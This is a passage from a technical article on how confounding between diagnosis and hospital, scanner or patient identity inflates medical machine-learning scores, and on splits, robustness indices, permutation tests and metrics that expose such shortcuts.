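| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the link between diagnosis and hospital grew stronger, the networks did better on data from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on data from Indiana. Because few patients have pneumonia, V stays low even in the most extreme cohorts, where 99% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital.

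The rise in scores on the familiar hospitals is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort. The significance tests compared each network's score on the familiar hospitals with its score in Indiana, but did not compare the networks' Indiana scores with each other.

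Differences in labelling may also have contributed. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Moving the pneumonia cases from NIH to Mount Sinai therefore also changed what the label meant. Later studies tested on the same hospitals with the link removed, which avoids the problem of using a third hospital, but labelling standards can still differ between the hospitals.

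Balancing the hospitals may not be enough either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a smaller version of the same shortcut existed even within one hospital.

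### Five strengths and four diagnoses

Carretero and colleagues applied the step-by-step design to microscope slides of tissue. They chose four two-class tasks and kept slides from two medical centres for each. The last column below uses the size rule from the previous section to give the largest training set that could go from V = 0 to V = 1 with equal classes if every slide were available for training.

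| Task | Classes | Centre A | Centre B | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | benign / malignant | 133 / 136 | 166 / 191 | 272 |
| Lymph nodes | without / with cancer | 150 / 95 | 89 / 65 | 178 |
| Breast | ductal / lobular cancer | 91 / 18 | 74 / 21 | 42 |
| Lung | adenocarcinoma / squamous cell cancer | 84 / 50 | 91 / 41 | 100 |

The breast task has only 39 slides of lobular cancer in total, so its results depend on very few patients.

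A tissue slide is too large to feed to a network whole. A *pathology foundation model*, a large network pre-trained on tissue images, first turns each small patch of the slide into a list of features. A smaller network, the *aggregator*, then combines these lists to predict the diagnosis. Carretero and colleagues left six foundation models unchanged and trained two kinds of aggregator, ABMIL and TransMIL, on their features. They did not standardise the stain colours, because that could have hidden differences between centres.

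They trained at five strengths of the link, V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At each strength they used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. For each fold they drew ten random training sets and kept the test slides the same, which gives 50 runs for every point on a curve. With six models, two aggregators, four tasks, five strengths, and versions with and without a correction, the experiment comes to 24,000 runs.

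The score at each strength is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes. To summarise a curve, Carretero and colleagues calculate the area under it (AUCC). With five equally spaced strengths this is

AUCC = (B₀ + 2B₀.₂₅ + 2B₀.₅ + 2B₀.₇₅ + B₁) / 8,

where each B is the balanced accuracy after training at that V. Guessing gives 50, and the number mixes how accurate a model is with how much it loses. The table shows the AUCC for uncorrected features, by task for ABMIL and averaged over the tasks for both aggregators.

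| Foundation model | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung | ABMIL average | TransMIL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

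Accuracy fell across models and tasks as the link between diagnosis and hospital grew stronger. The exceptions were CONCH and KEEP on the breast task, which lost little accuracy even at high V. Both were trained on images paired with text, while the other four models were trained on images alone. Two models are too few to conclude that the text helped, especially since KEEP had the lowest ABMIL score of all the models on the lymph node task.

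The aggregator also affected performance. ABMIL had the higher average for five of the six models and averaged 1.18 points higher across all six. For CONCH on the lymph nodes, the gap was 13 points (79.1 against 66.2). A ranking of foundation models therefore describes how they perform with a particular aggregator.

### Correcting the features for the hospital

If each hospital shifts the features in its own way, subtracting the shift might remove the shortcut. *ComBat*, a method from genetics, estimates how a centre changes the average and the spread of each feature and then reverses the change. Carretero and colleagues repeated all their experiments with ComBat-corrected features. The AUCC went down in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregator and task and up in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points.

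| Task | Combinations that improved | Average change in AUCC |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| Lymph nodes | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| Breast | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |
| Lung | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |

A small calculation shows how such a correction can do harm. Suppose a feature is 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, and North's scanner adds 2 to every value. A share p of North's patients are sick, and a share 1 − p of South's. North's average is then 2 + p and South's is 1 − p. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves these values:

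| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1 − p | p |
| Healthy | −p | −(1 − p) |

The correction removes the scanner's 2, and it works perfectly when p is 0.5. As p rises, however, the two cells that supply most of the training data (sick patients in North and healthy ones in South) move closer together. The gap between them is 2(1 − p), which equals 1 − V. At V = 1 the gap is zero, so the correction has removed the effect of the disease along with that of the scanner.

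ComBat can account for the diagnosis when it estimates a hospital's effect, which helps at intermediate values of V. This cannot help at V = 1, because the diagnosis and the hospital coincide. This limit may explain some of the losses. On the breast task, CONCH and KEEP, which had the most disease information to lose at high V, lost between 4.0 and 8.5 points, while no other model lost more than about 2.

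### PathoROB and the robustness index

Carretero and colleagues built on *PathoROB*, a benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues. Their article appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, according to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, with images of lymph nodes, oesophageal cancer and several cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection.

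PathoROB combines two kinds of test. The first trains a simple linear classifier to predict a diagnosis from a foundation model's features as V rises from 0 to 1. The second needs no confounded training and produces a *robustness index*, which describes whether images with similar features tend to share a diagnosis or a hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarises the results of Kömen and colleagues. Across 20 models, the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is the best possible value. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Drops in performance between centres remained even when the researchers both standardised the stains and corrected the features for the centre.

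*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced the first version of the index. For each of 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres, it finds the 50 neighbours with the most similar features. It then divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

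The same study examined how such neighbourhoods affect predictions. When a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer, the researchers checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

PathoROB uses a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the centre, or neither, because they don't show which of the two made the images similar. The index is

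RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another centre, and OS the number with another diagnosis from the same centre, both added up over all images.

A tumour image from North might have eleven neighbours, of which eight are tumours from North, two are tumours from South and one is healthy tissue from North. The original ratio is then (8 + 2)/(8 + 1) = 1.11, while the PathoROB index is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. The eight uninformative neighbours pull the original ratio towards 1, which makes models look more alike than they are. A value from one version therefore gives little information about a value from the other.

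### Does the index predict the loss?

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) compared the two kinds of test on 20 foundation models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They trained linear classifiers at increasing values of V, repeated this with 20 random samples, and expressed each model's loss of accuracy as a share of its above-chance accuracy at V = 0. Models with a higher robustness index lost less. On centres that also appeared in training, the rank correlation between the index and the performance retained was 0.86 to 0.92 across the three image collections.

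This is good evidence that the index can rank models by their vulnerability, at least when a linear classifier uses the features unchanged. Much of the index's information comes from how recognisable the centre is. On the lymph-node images, most models recognised tumours about equally well. They differed mainly in how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the centre, and this accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the index.

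Grisi and colleagues also found that the index considers only eleven neighbours of each lymph-node image, and that for most images none of these is informative. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the images contributed to the score, so the index compared models on different images.

They propose a margin that every image can have. For each image, they take the average distance d_SO to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centres, and the average distance d_OS to the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same centre. The margin is

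(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If the distances are 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is 0.33. A negative value means the centre outweighs the diagnosis. The median margin predicted the loss about as well as the index did, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. On centres absent from training, the correlations were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, because an unfamiliar centre causes errors of its own.

A model with a high median margin can still fail on some images. Virchow2 had one of the two highest medians on the lymph nodes, yet 12.9% of its images had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L, which had the lowest median. In every model, the average margin of the worst tenth of images was negative.

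A model can have a good index and still be inaccurate. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate biopsies from nine patients, training on eight slides and testing on the ninth. Virchow2, the most robust model by the original index, classified 47.2% of the patches correctly, tying for the lowest accuracy. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy (59.7%), even though its features identified the slide more reliably than any other model's. The test was not confounded, because all nine slides came from one centre and each contained several tissue classes. But it shows that features can carry a lot of information about an image's source and still be the most useful ones available.

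Carretero and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. The two most robust models by the index, CONCH and KEEP, had the highest average AUCC, and the two least robust, Kaiko and H-Optimus-1, had the lowest. But the index did not predict KEEP's poor result on the lymph nodes.

Pre-training data may also affect the index. Midnight-12k, which was pre-trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh by median margin on the lymph nodes but first on the TCGA images. Grisi and colleagues found some evidence that this overlap helped. The overlap cannot fully explain the result, since Midnight-12k also ranked first on the oesophageal images and other models trained on TCGA had no such advantage.

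### Fine-tuning models to ignore the scanner

In 2026, several groups tried to raise the index by training existing foundation models further. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raising the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.81. Its features for the lymph-node images clustered by medical centre before fine-tuning and by diagnosis afterwards, although none of those centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Average performance on three collections of other pathology tasks also improved. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Waiv, do not describe the fine-tuning recipe, so other groups cannot reproduce it.

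*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, an open alternative. It uses a dataset with 91 versions of the same block of tissue samples, one for each combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. During training, the model sees a patch from one version and has to pick out the matching patch among 900 from another. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue to find the match.

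SPECTRA raised the index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Results also improved on average in tests that they did not use for that decision. Average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038 across 38 classification tasks on a separate cancer collection. In a smaller study, *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) combined a small trainable add-on with strong image augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

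On one TCGA classification task, SPECTRA's models did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, the code for a slide's source is specific to one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that can identify the source can also infer the cancer type. The drop could mean that the fine-tuned models use this shortcut less or that they have lost useful biological information, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

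Training at several values of V could show whether fine-tuning removes only the shortcut or also removes biological information. If it removes only the shortcut, the old and new features should do equally well after training at V = 0, and the new ones should do better at V = 1. If it also removes biological information, the new features should already do worse at V = 0. Neither Filiot and colleagues nor the SPECTRA study ran this test. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model performs a particular task under new conditions. The correlation across 20 existing models cannot replace the test, because a procedure that raises a model's index may not reduce its loss by the same amount.

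### Attributes that models ignore

These experiments are based on the assumption that the hospital is worth testing. For the breast scans in *SpurBreast*, Won and colleagues instead searched for attributes that mislead a model. They had more than 100 to choose from, including patients' medical histories, tumour characteristics and scanner settings. Many were unusable because values were missing for too many patients or one value was too rare. Nipple retraction, for example, affected too few patients to fill a training set.

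They built a fully confounded split for each usable attribute and looked for a large drop from validation to test accuracy. Magnetic field strength and image orientation caused large drops, while ethnicity, menopause status and type of surgery had much weaker effects.

Won and colleagues list 0.62 and 0.41 as ResNet-50's positive and negative predictive values. In nearly every row of their results, however, the two values average to the overall accuracy, as the accuracies on tumour and healthy images would in a balanced test. If they are those accuracies, the network predicted a tumour in 62% of the images that had one and 59% of those that didn't, so the field-strength shortcut left its answers almost unrelated to the disease.

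The results for the weaker attributes are harder to interpret. The scans were taken before surgery, so they can reflect the type of surgery at most indirectly. ResNet-50 also reached only 53% accuracy on the training images in that split, so it had barely learned the task at all. In the ethnicity split, it reached 97% in training, 85% in validation and 72% in the test. The drop from validation to test suggests that it used ethnicity to some extent, and the drop from training to validation suggests that it also memorised individual patients.

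If a designer raised V step by step for an attribute that models largely ignore, accuracy would barely change and the models would seem robust. Checking whether a network can recognise the attribute from the images helps but isn't sufficient. Nearly all of the 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested identified the centre of the lymph-node images with over 90% accuracy, yet they differed greatly in how much performance they lost. A more reliable check is to train a standard model at V = 1 and V = 0 first, and score it on the uncorrelated test set each time. If the scores are close, the values in between are unlikely to be worth the computing time, and the designer should look for another attribute.

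## Checking the split for leaks and unplanned cues

A confounded split can mislead even when every cell has the right number of examples. The same patients may appear in training and test, or something the designer didn't plan to vary may change with the phone or hospital. The designer should look for both faults before comparing methods, starting with shared patients because that overlap distorts all the later checks.

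### People on both sides of the split

Many medical datasets contain several recordings of each person. A *record-wise* split assigns the recordings to training or test at random, so most people end up in both. A *subject-wise* split puts all of a person's recordings in either training or test. When the class is a diagnosis, only a subject-wise split measures how well a model diagnoses new patients.

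Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the difference with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers are sick misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient, so it is right half the time. If each person supplies ten recordings, nine for training and one for testing, a model can learn that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it scores 100%. It has learned to recognise these four people, which doesn't help it classify anyone else. This is called *identity confounding*.

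Saeb and colleagues (2017) reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 28 had used record-wise splits. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. EEG (electroencephalography) measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) found that only 17 of 63 studies had clearly avoided putting segments from the same person in both the training and test sets.

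Brookshire and colleagues also measured the effect themselves, as did Aggul (2026) in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* and Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. The table gives balanced accuracy for Aggul and accuracy for the other two.

| Study | Task | People | Same people in training and test | New people in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease from EEG | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
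| Aggul | ADHD from EEG | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease from EEG | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Depression from speech | 189 | 97.7% | 58.7% |

Yeh and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest, because they used the same 714 test segments and the same number of training segments (5,117) both times. They only changed whether 714 of the training segments came from the test speakers. Even 58.7% is less impressive than it looks, because about 55% of the test segments seem to belong to one class. Another of their models scored 54.76% with both training sets, and its F1 score is exactly what a model would get by giving every segment the same answer.

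The size of the drop also depends on the model. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports a drop of more than 24 points for models using hand-designed features, compared with the 35 points Aggul found on the same 121 children.

The leak inflates scores most when each person has only one label. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning models*, trained over 100,000 models on three tasks. For Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, three of their four network types came close to 100% with record-wise splits and did far worse on new people. The gap was much smaller when the task was identifying which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Everyone performed all of the movements, so recognising the person did not reveal the label. Brookshire and colleagues similarly found a smaller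 drop, from 79.1% to 65.1%, when a model had to find seizures within patients' recordings.

#### What the leak does to a confounded split

Patients who appear in both training and test data inflate a model's score in an ordinary test, and in a confounded split they can also make the model seem to use a shortcut when it doesn't. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 98% of new scans from patients it saw in training and 70% of scans from other patients, whichever hospital they come from. If the aligned test cells contain familiar patients and the conflicting cells contain new ones, the model will score 28 points lower on the conflicting cells, and the designer would probably blame the hospital for the gap.

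Patients with scans from both hospitals cause the opposite error. A model that has memorised such a patient from North may also classify the patient's South scan correctly, which raises the score on the conflicting cells and hides the model's reliance on a shortcut.

The basic check is to list the people in training and test and confirm that nobody is on both lists. This only works if the identifiers are reliable. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* (2026) had to combine each identifier with the diagnosis to make it unique, because the folders for different diagnoses reused the same identifiers. Two hospitals may also give the same patient different numbers, so the patient could be in both training and test without the lists showing it.

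#### When identity is the class

When each person is a class, everyone in the test set must also be in the training set, so the designer has to split the data by recording session instead of by person. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that recordings made close together share slow drifts and background brain activity, and recommends splitting by session or block when the same person is in both sets. The same applies to motion data, where two neighbouring two-second pieces may come from the same walk.

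If the twenty people in the phone example carried both phones at the same time, the iPhone recording in training and the Android recording in the test would capture the same steps. A model could then match recordings of the same walk without learning how each person walks. The control model, which trains on everyone's recordings from both phones, has a similar problem if its training and test recordings come from the same session. Its score would be too high, which would make the confounded model's drop in score look larger than it is. Recording each phone on at least two days, and training and testing on different days, avoids both problems.

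### Cues that travel with the chosen attribute

A domain attribute rarely changes on its own. Many people start wearing glasses as they get older, so photographs of a person with glasses may also show an older face. Switching from an iPhone to an Android phone often also changes the day of the recording. The subject groups may also differ in age or sex by chance.

The *cue-only test* measures how much an unplanned cue could help a classifier. The designer removes everything from the input except the suspected cue, trains a classifier to predict the class from what is left, and compares its score with the score expected from guessing. When each class is a person, predicting the subject group is easier than predicting the person.

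Suppose group A wears glasses in training and group B does not, and the swapped test reverses this. The designer estimates the age of the person in every photograph and finds that 70% of group A's training photographs show someone over 50, compared with 30% of group B's. A classifier that assigns everyone over 50 to group A and everyone else to group B is therefore right 70% of the time in training. Its score on the swapped cells shows whether age still predicts the group there, no longer predicts it, or predicts the opposite group.

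| Relation between age and the split | Training cells | Swapped cells | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age is unrelated to the group | 50% | 50% | none |
| The people in group A are older | 70% | 70% | age helps the model and can hide its use of glasses |
| People look older in their photographs with glasses | 70% | 30% | age misleads the model in the same way as glasses |

If the people in one group are older, dividing everyone into groups again to balance their ages solves the problem. If the same person's age differs between photographs with and without glasses, the designer can choose photographs in which each person looks about the same age in both. If that leaves too few photographs, the designer should describe the attribute as "glasses and age", because the test cannot separate the two.

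Holding out whole people does not remove such cues. Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group (73.9 against 63.9), so a model could have used signs of age to classify new people too. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) warns that age and sex both affect the voice, so a classifier may partly learn those instead of the disease. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in their Parkinson's data by using only men and pairing patients with healthy people of the same age.

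#### Predicting gender without the person

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) applied the cue-only test to four image collections used to measure whether models treat men and women differently. They balanced the number of men and women and then reduced each image in four ways. For colour, they shrank it to 8 × 8 pixels, and for lighting they also averaged the colour values within each patch. For objects, they kept only a list of the items a detector found. For background, they blacked out the person. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a classifier predicted the person's gender correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

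| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

Objects were the strongest cue in all four collections, while lighting was nearly useless in three. The background scores may be slightly too high as a measure of the scenery alone, because the blacked-out area still shows the person's size and position.

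Hirota and colleagues tested whether models respond to these cues by altering one at a time and measuring how much each model's bias score changed. Hiding 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background often changed the score considerably, while changes in lighting usually had little effect. One model, Qwen2-VL, went from least biased to second most biased on FACET when they hid objects.

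Stronger cues tended to cause larger changes, but the correlation was only 0.31 for models that answer questions in text and 0.54 for CLIP-type models. The cue-only test is therefore useful for choosing which cues to investigate, but it poorly predicts how much harm each will do.

#### Diagnosing patients from silence

In speech data, the parts of a recording without speech can serve as the cue. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extracted these parts from clinical recordings, joined them and trained classifiers on them, with different speakers in training and test. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine how many members of each class a model identifies with how often its predictions of that class are correct. The last column is calculated from the number of speakers in each class.

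| Collection | Condition | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The result for TORGO is striking, but a fifth of 15 speakers is only three, so the test is weak evidence about speakers in general. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, which might be audible in the silent parts. On DAIC-WOZ, silence did as well as the full recording, but neither did much better than calling everyone healthy. Neurovoz is perhaps the most instructive case, because silence carried information about the diagnosis even though, according to the protocol, everyone was recorded with the same equipment under the same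 conditions.

Removing one suspected cue may not be enough. The TORGO classifiers relied heavily on loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. When Jouaiti and Ma gave all recordings the same overall loudness, classification from silence alone still scored 0.92. The designer should repeat the cue-only test after any such correction.

### Whether the model can detect the domain and learn the task

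When confounding barely lowers a model's score, the model may have ignored the domain, been unable to detect it, or learned too little about the task to have much accuracy to lose. Two measurements can rule out the last two explanations.

To find out whether the domain is detectable, the designer trains the same kind of network to predict it, on data where every domain has the same mix of classes. The test must use people who are not in the training data. Otherwise, if each patient attended only one hospital, the network could appear to recognise the hospital when it had only memorised the patients. Jouaiti and Ma ran a similar check on UCLASS, a collection of recordings of people who stutter, and identified the recording site from silence alone with an F1 score of up to 0.89.

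The standard sets pass this check easily. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, trained classifiers that recognised the background in Waterbirds with 94.8% accuracy and gender in CelebA with 97.7%. They also used MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that contain negation words are often contradictions, and a classifier detected those words with 99.9% accuracy.

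The second measurement is the model's baseline score after training at V = 0, which has to be well above guessing. Yeh and colleagues' results show why both measurements matter. When the test speakers also appeared in training, four versions of XLSR-eGeMAPS gained between zero and eight points, while a fine-tuned Wav2Vec model gained 39. The small gain for XLSR-eGeMAPS is not evidence of robustness, because it could neither recognise speakers nor detect depression well. It identified the speaker only 5% to 10% of the time, against 91% for the Wav2Vec model and 2.6% for guessing. Its accuracy at detecting depression in new speakers was 55% to 59%, hardly better than giving everyone the same answer.

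A lower detection score doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone. Adversarial training reduced the Wav2Vec model's speaker identification from 91% to 67%, but its accuracy with familiar speakers stayed at 94.8%, compared with 62.4% for new ones.

### Permutation tests for confounding

Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed a test that shows how much of a record-wise score could come from recognising people. They illustrate it with two recordings from each of eight people, four sick and four healthy.

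1. Put one recording of each person into the training set and the other into the test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the eight people, giving both recordings of a person the same new label.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels in the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions) and collect the scores.
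5. Train and score the model once with the real diagnoses, and compare the result with the collected scores.

The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, so on average a model can only beat an AUROC of 0.5 by recognising people. If the shuffled-label scores centre well above 0.5, the split has identity confounding. The share of these scores that equal or exceed the real score is a p-value for whether the model has also learned something about the disease. With eight people there are only 70 ways to label four as sick, so the p-value cannot fall much below 1/70, or 1.4%.

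On voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the shuffled scores centred on 0.95. The real score was in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the model had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's beyond who was speaking. On a finger-tapping task with 22 people, the real score was at the upper end of the shuffled scores, which suggests that the model had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled scores fell as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to recognise in a larger group.

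These results also bear on a dispute about Saeb and colleagues' advice. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), Max Little argued that subject-wise splitting leaves an important problem unsolved. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) recounts a suggestion by Little and colleagues that subject-wise tests might overstate the error, rather than record-wise tests understating it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model with no information about the disease reached 0.95 on a record-wise split. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find that their models learned too little when trained on some people and tested on others, but they recommend recruiting more people rather than splitting by record.

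#### Shuffling within each hospital

When domain and label are confounded, a designer can adapt the test by shuffling labels only within each domain. Suppose North hospital has 95 sick and 5 healthy patients, and South hospital has 5 sick and 95 healthy patients, with one scan each. The designer divides the patients into training and test sets that both keep these proportions, then shuffles the diagnoses within each hospital, separately for each set. Each hospital keeps its share of sick patients, but within a hospital the labels no longer depend on what the scans show.

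A model that recognises the hospital perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.95 with these shuffled labels. If the same model scores 0.96 with the real diagnoses, nearly all of that score could come from recognising the hospital. If it scores 0.99, the extra 0.04 is evidence that it also uses signs of illness, provided that few of the shuffled scores reach 0.99. The model may still rely on the hospital when the two cues disagree, so this check does not replace a test on conflicting examples.

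The test is useless on a fully confounded training set. All of North's patients have the same label, so shuffling labels among them changes nothing, and the real score always equals the shuffled scores.

### Searching for hard splits automatically

The cue-only test can check only for cues the designer already suspects. Bao and Barzilay's algorithm, Learning to Split, needs no information about possible cues. It looks for a division of the data on which a model fails, using a *splitter* to divide the examples and a *predictor* to learn the task.

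The splitter starts with a random division. A new predictor trains on one part and is tested on the other. The splitter then learns to move correctly predicted examples out of the test part and keep the mispredicted ones there, and the cycle repeats with a new predictor. The process usually settles within 50 rounds. Two penalties prevent trivial solutions, such as a tiny training set or one with only positive examples. The first keeps about 75% of the examples in training, and the second keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts.

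On MNLI, a standard language model had 79.4% accuracy with a random split and 27.8% with the split the algorithm found. The low score alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the algorithm collects examples that models get wrong. It is more informative that most sentence pairs with negation words were contradictions in the training part, while most were not in the test part. The algorithm had found a known shortcut without any prior information about it. On Waterbirds, it likewise strengthened the link between landbirds and land backgrounds in the training part.

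Before building the confounded split, the designer can run the algorithm on the pool of recordings and compare the two parts on every variable in the records. Bao and Barzilay did this with chemical compounds, where the task was to predict whether a compound activates a particular hormone receptor. Of the active compounds, 42% ended up in the test part. Of those that were also active in another assay, ATAD5, 83% did. A similar imbalance in handset model or recording date would suggest that the designer had missed a cue.

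The algorithm has two limitations. It can only find a shortcut if the pool contains some examples where the shortcut fails, so it doesn't work on a diagonal dataset like the one from the two hospitals. It also tends to put mislabelled examples in the test part, because the predictions of a model trained on correct labels don't match them. The designer should therefore look through a sample of the test part before concluding that a cue is responsible. Any wrong labels are worth correcting anyway, since a few dozen can outnumber the real conflicting examples in a strongly confounded training set.

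## Scoring so that reliance on the shortcut shows

Once the split is free of leaks, the designer needs scores that distinguish a model that recognises the disease from one that partly recognises the hospital. Average accuracy can fail to do this even on an uncorrelated test set. Suppose that in training most sick patients came from North and most healthy ones from South. The test set has 100 scans from each cell, and two models classify the following numbers correctly:

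| | Sick, North (aligned) | Healthy, South (aligned) | Sick, South (conflicting) | Healthy, North (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Model 2 | 98 | 98 | 40 | 64 |

Both models get 300 of the 400 scans right, but only Model 2 does much better when the hospital points to the right answer.

### The scores and what they hide

| Score | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | What it hides |
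|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | correct answers / all test examples | 75% | 75% | where the errors are |
| Accuracy per cell | correct answers in a cell / examples in that cell | 75% in all four | 98%, 98%, 40%, 64% | why a cell is worse |
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest accuracy of any cell | 75% | 40% | performance in all the other cells |
| Accuracy on conflicting examples, C | correct conflicting examples / all conflicting examples | 75% | 52% | differences between the conflicting cells |
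| Gap | A − C, where A is accuracy on aligned examples | 0 points | 46 points | the overall level of accuracy |
| Shortcut-following rate, F | conflicting examples answered with a class the domain suggests / all conflicting examples | 25% | 48% | errors that match the domain by chance |

With two classes, every wrong answer on a conflicting example matches the label associated with the hospital, so F is 1 − C. Model 1 therefore has a shortcut-following rate of 25% even if it never uses the hospital.

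The gap gives a better estimate of reliance in this case. As before, let s be the share of scans on which the model follows the domain and a its accuracy on the rest. Following the hospital always gives the right answer on aligned scans and the wrong one on conflicting scans, so

A = s + (1 − s)a and C = (1 − s)a, which gives s = A − C and a = C / (1 − s).

For Model 2, s is 46% and a is 0.52/0.54, or 96%, so it may recognise the disease better than Model 1 when it does not follow the hospital. The estimate assumes that conflicting scans are no harder than aligned ones, which the designer has to check separately.

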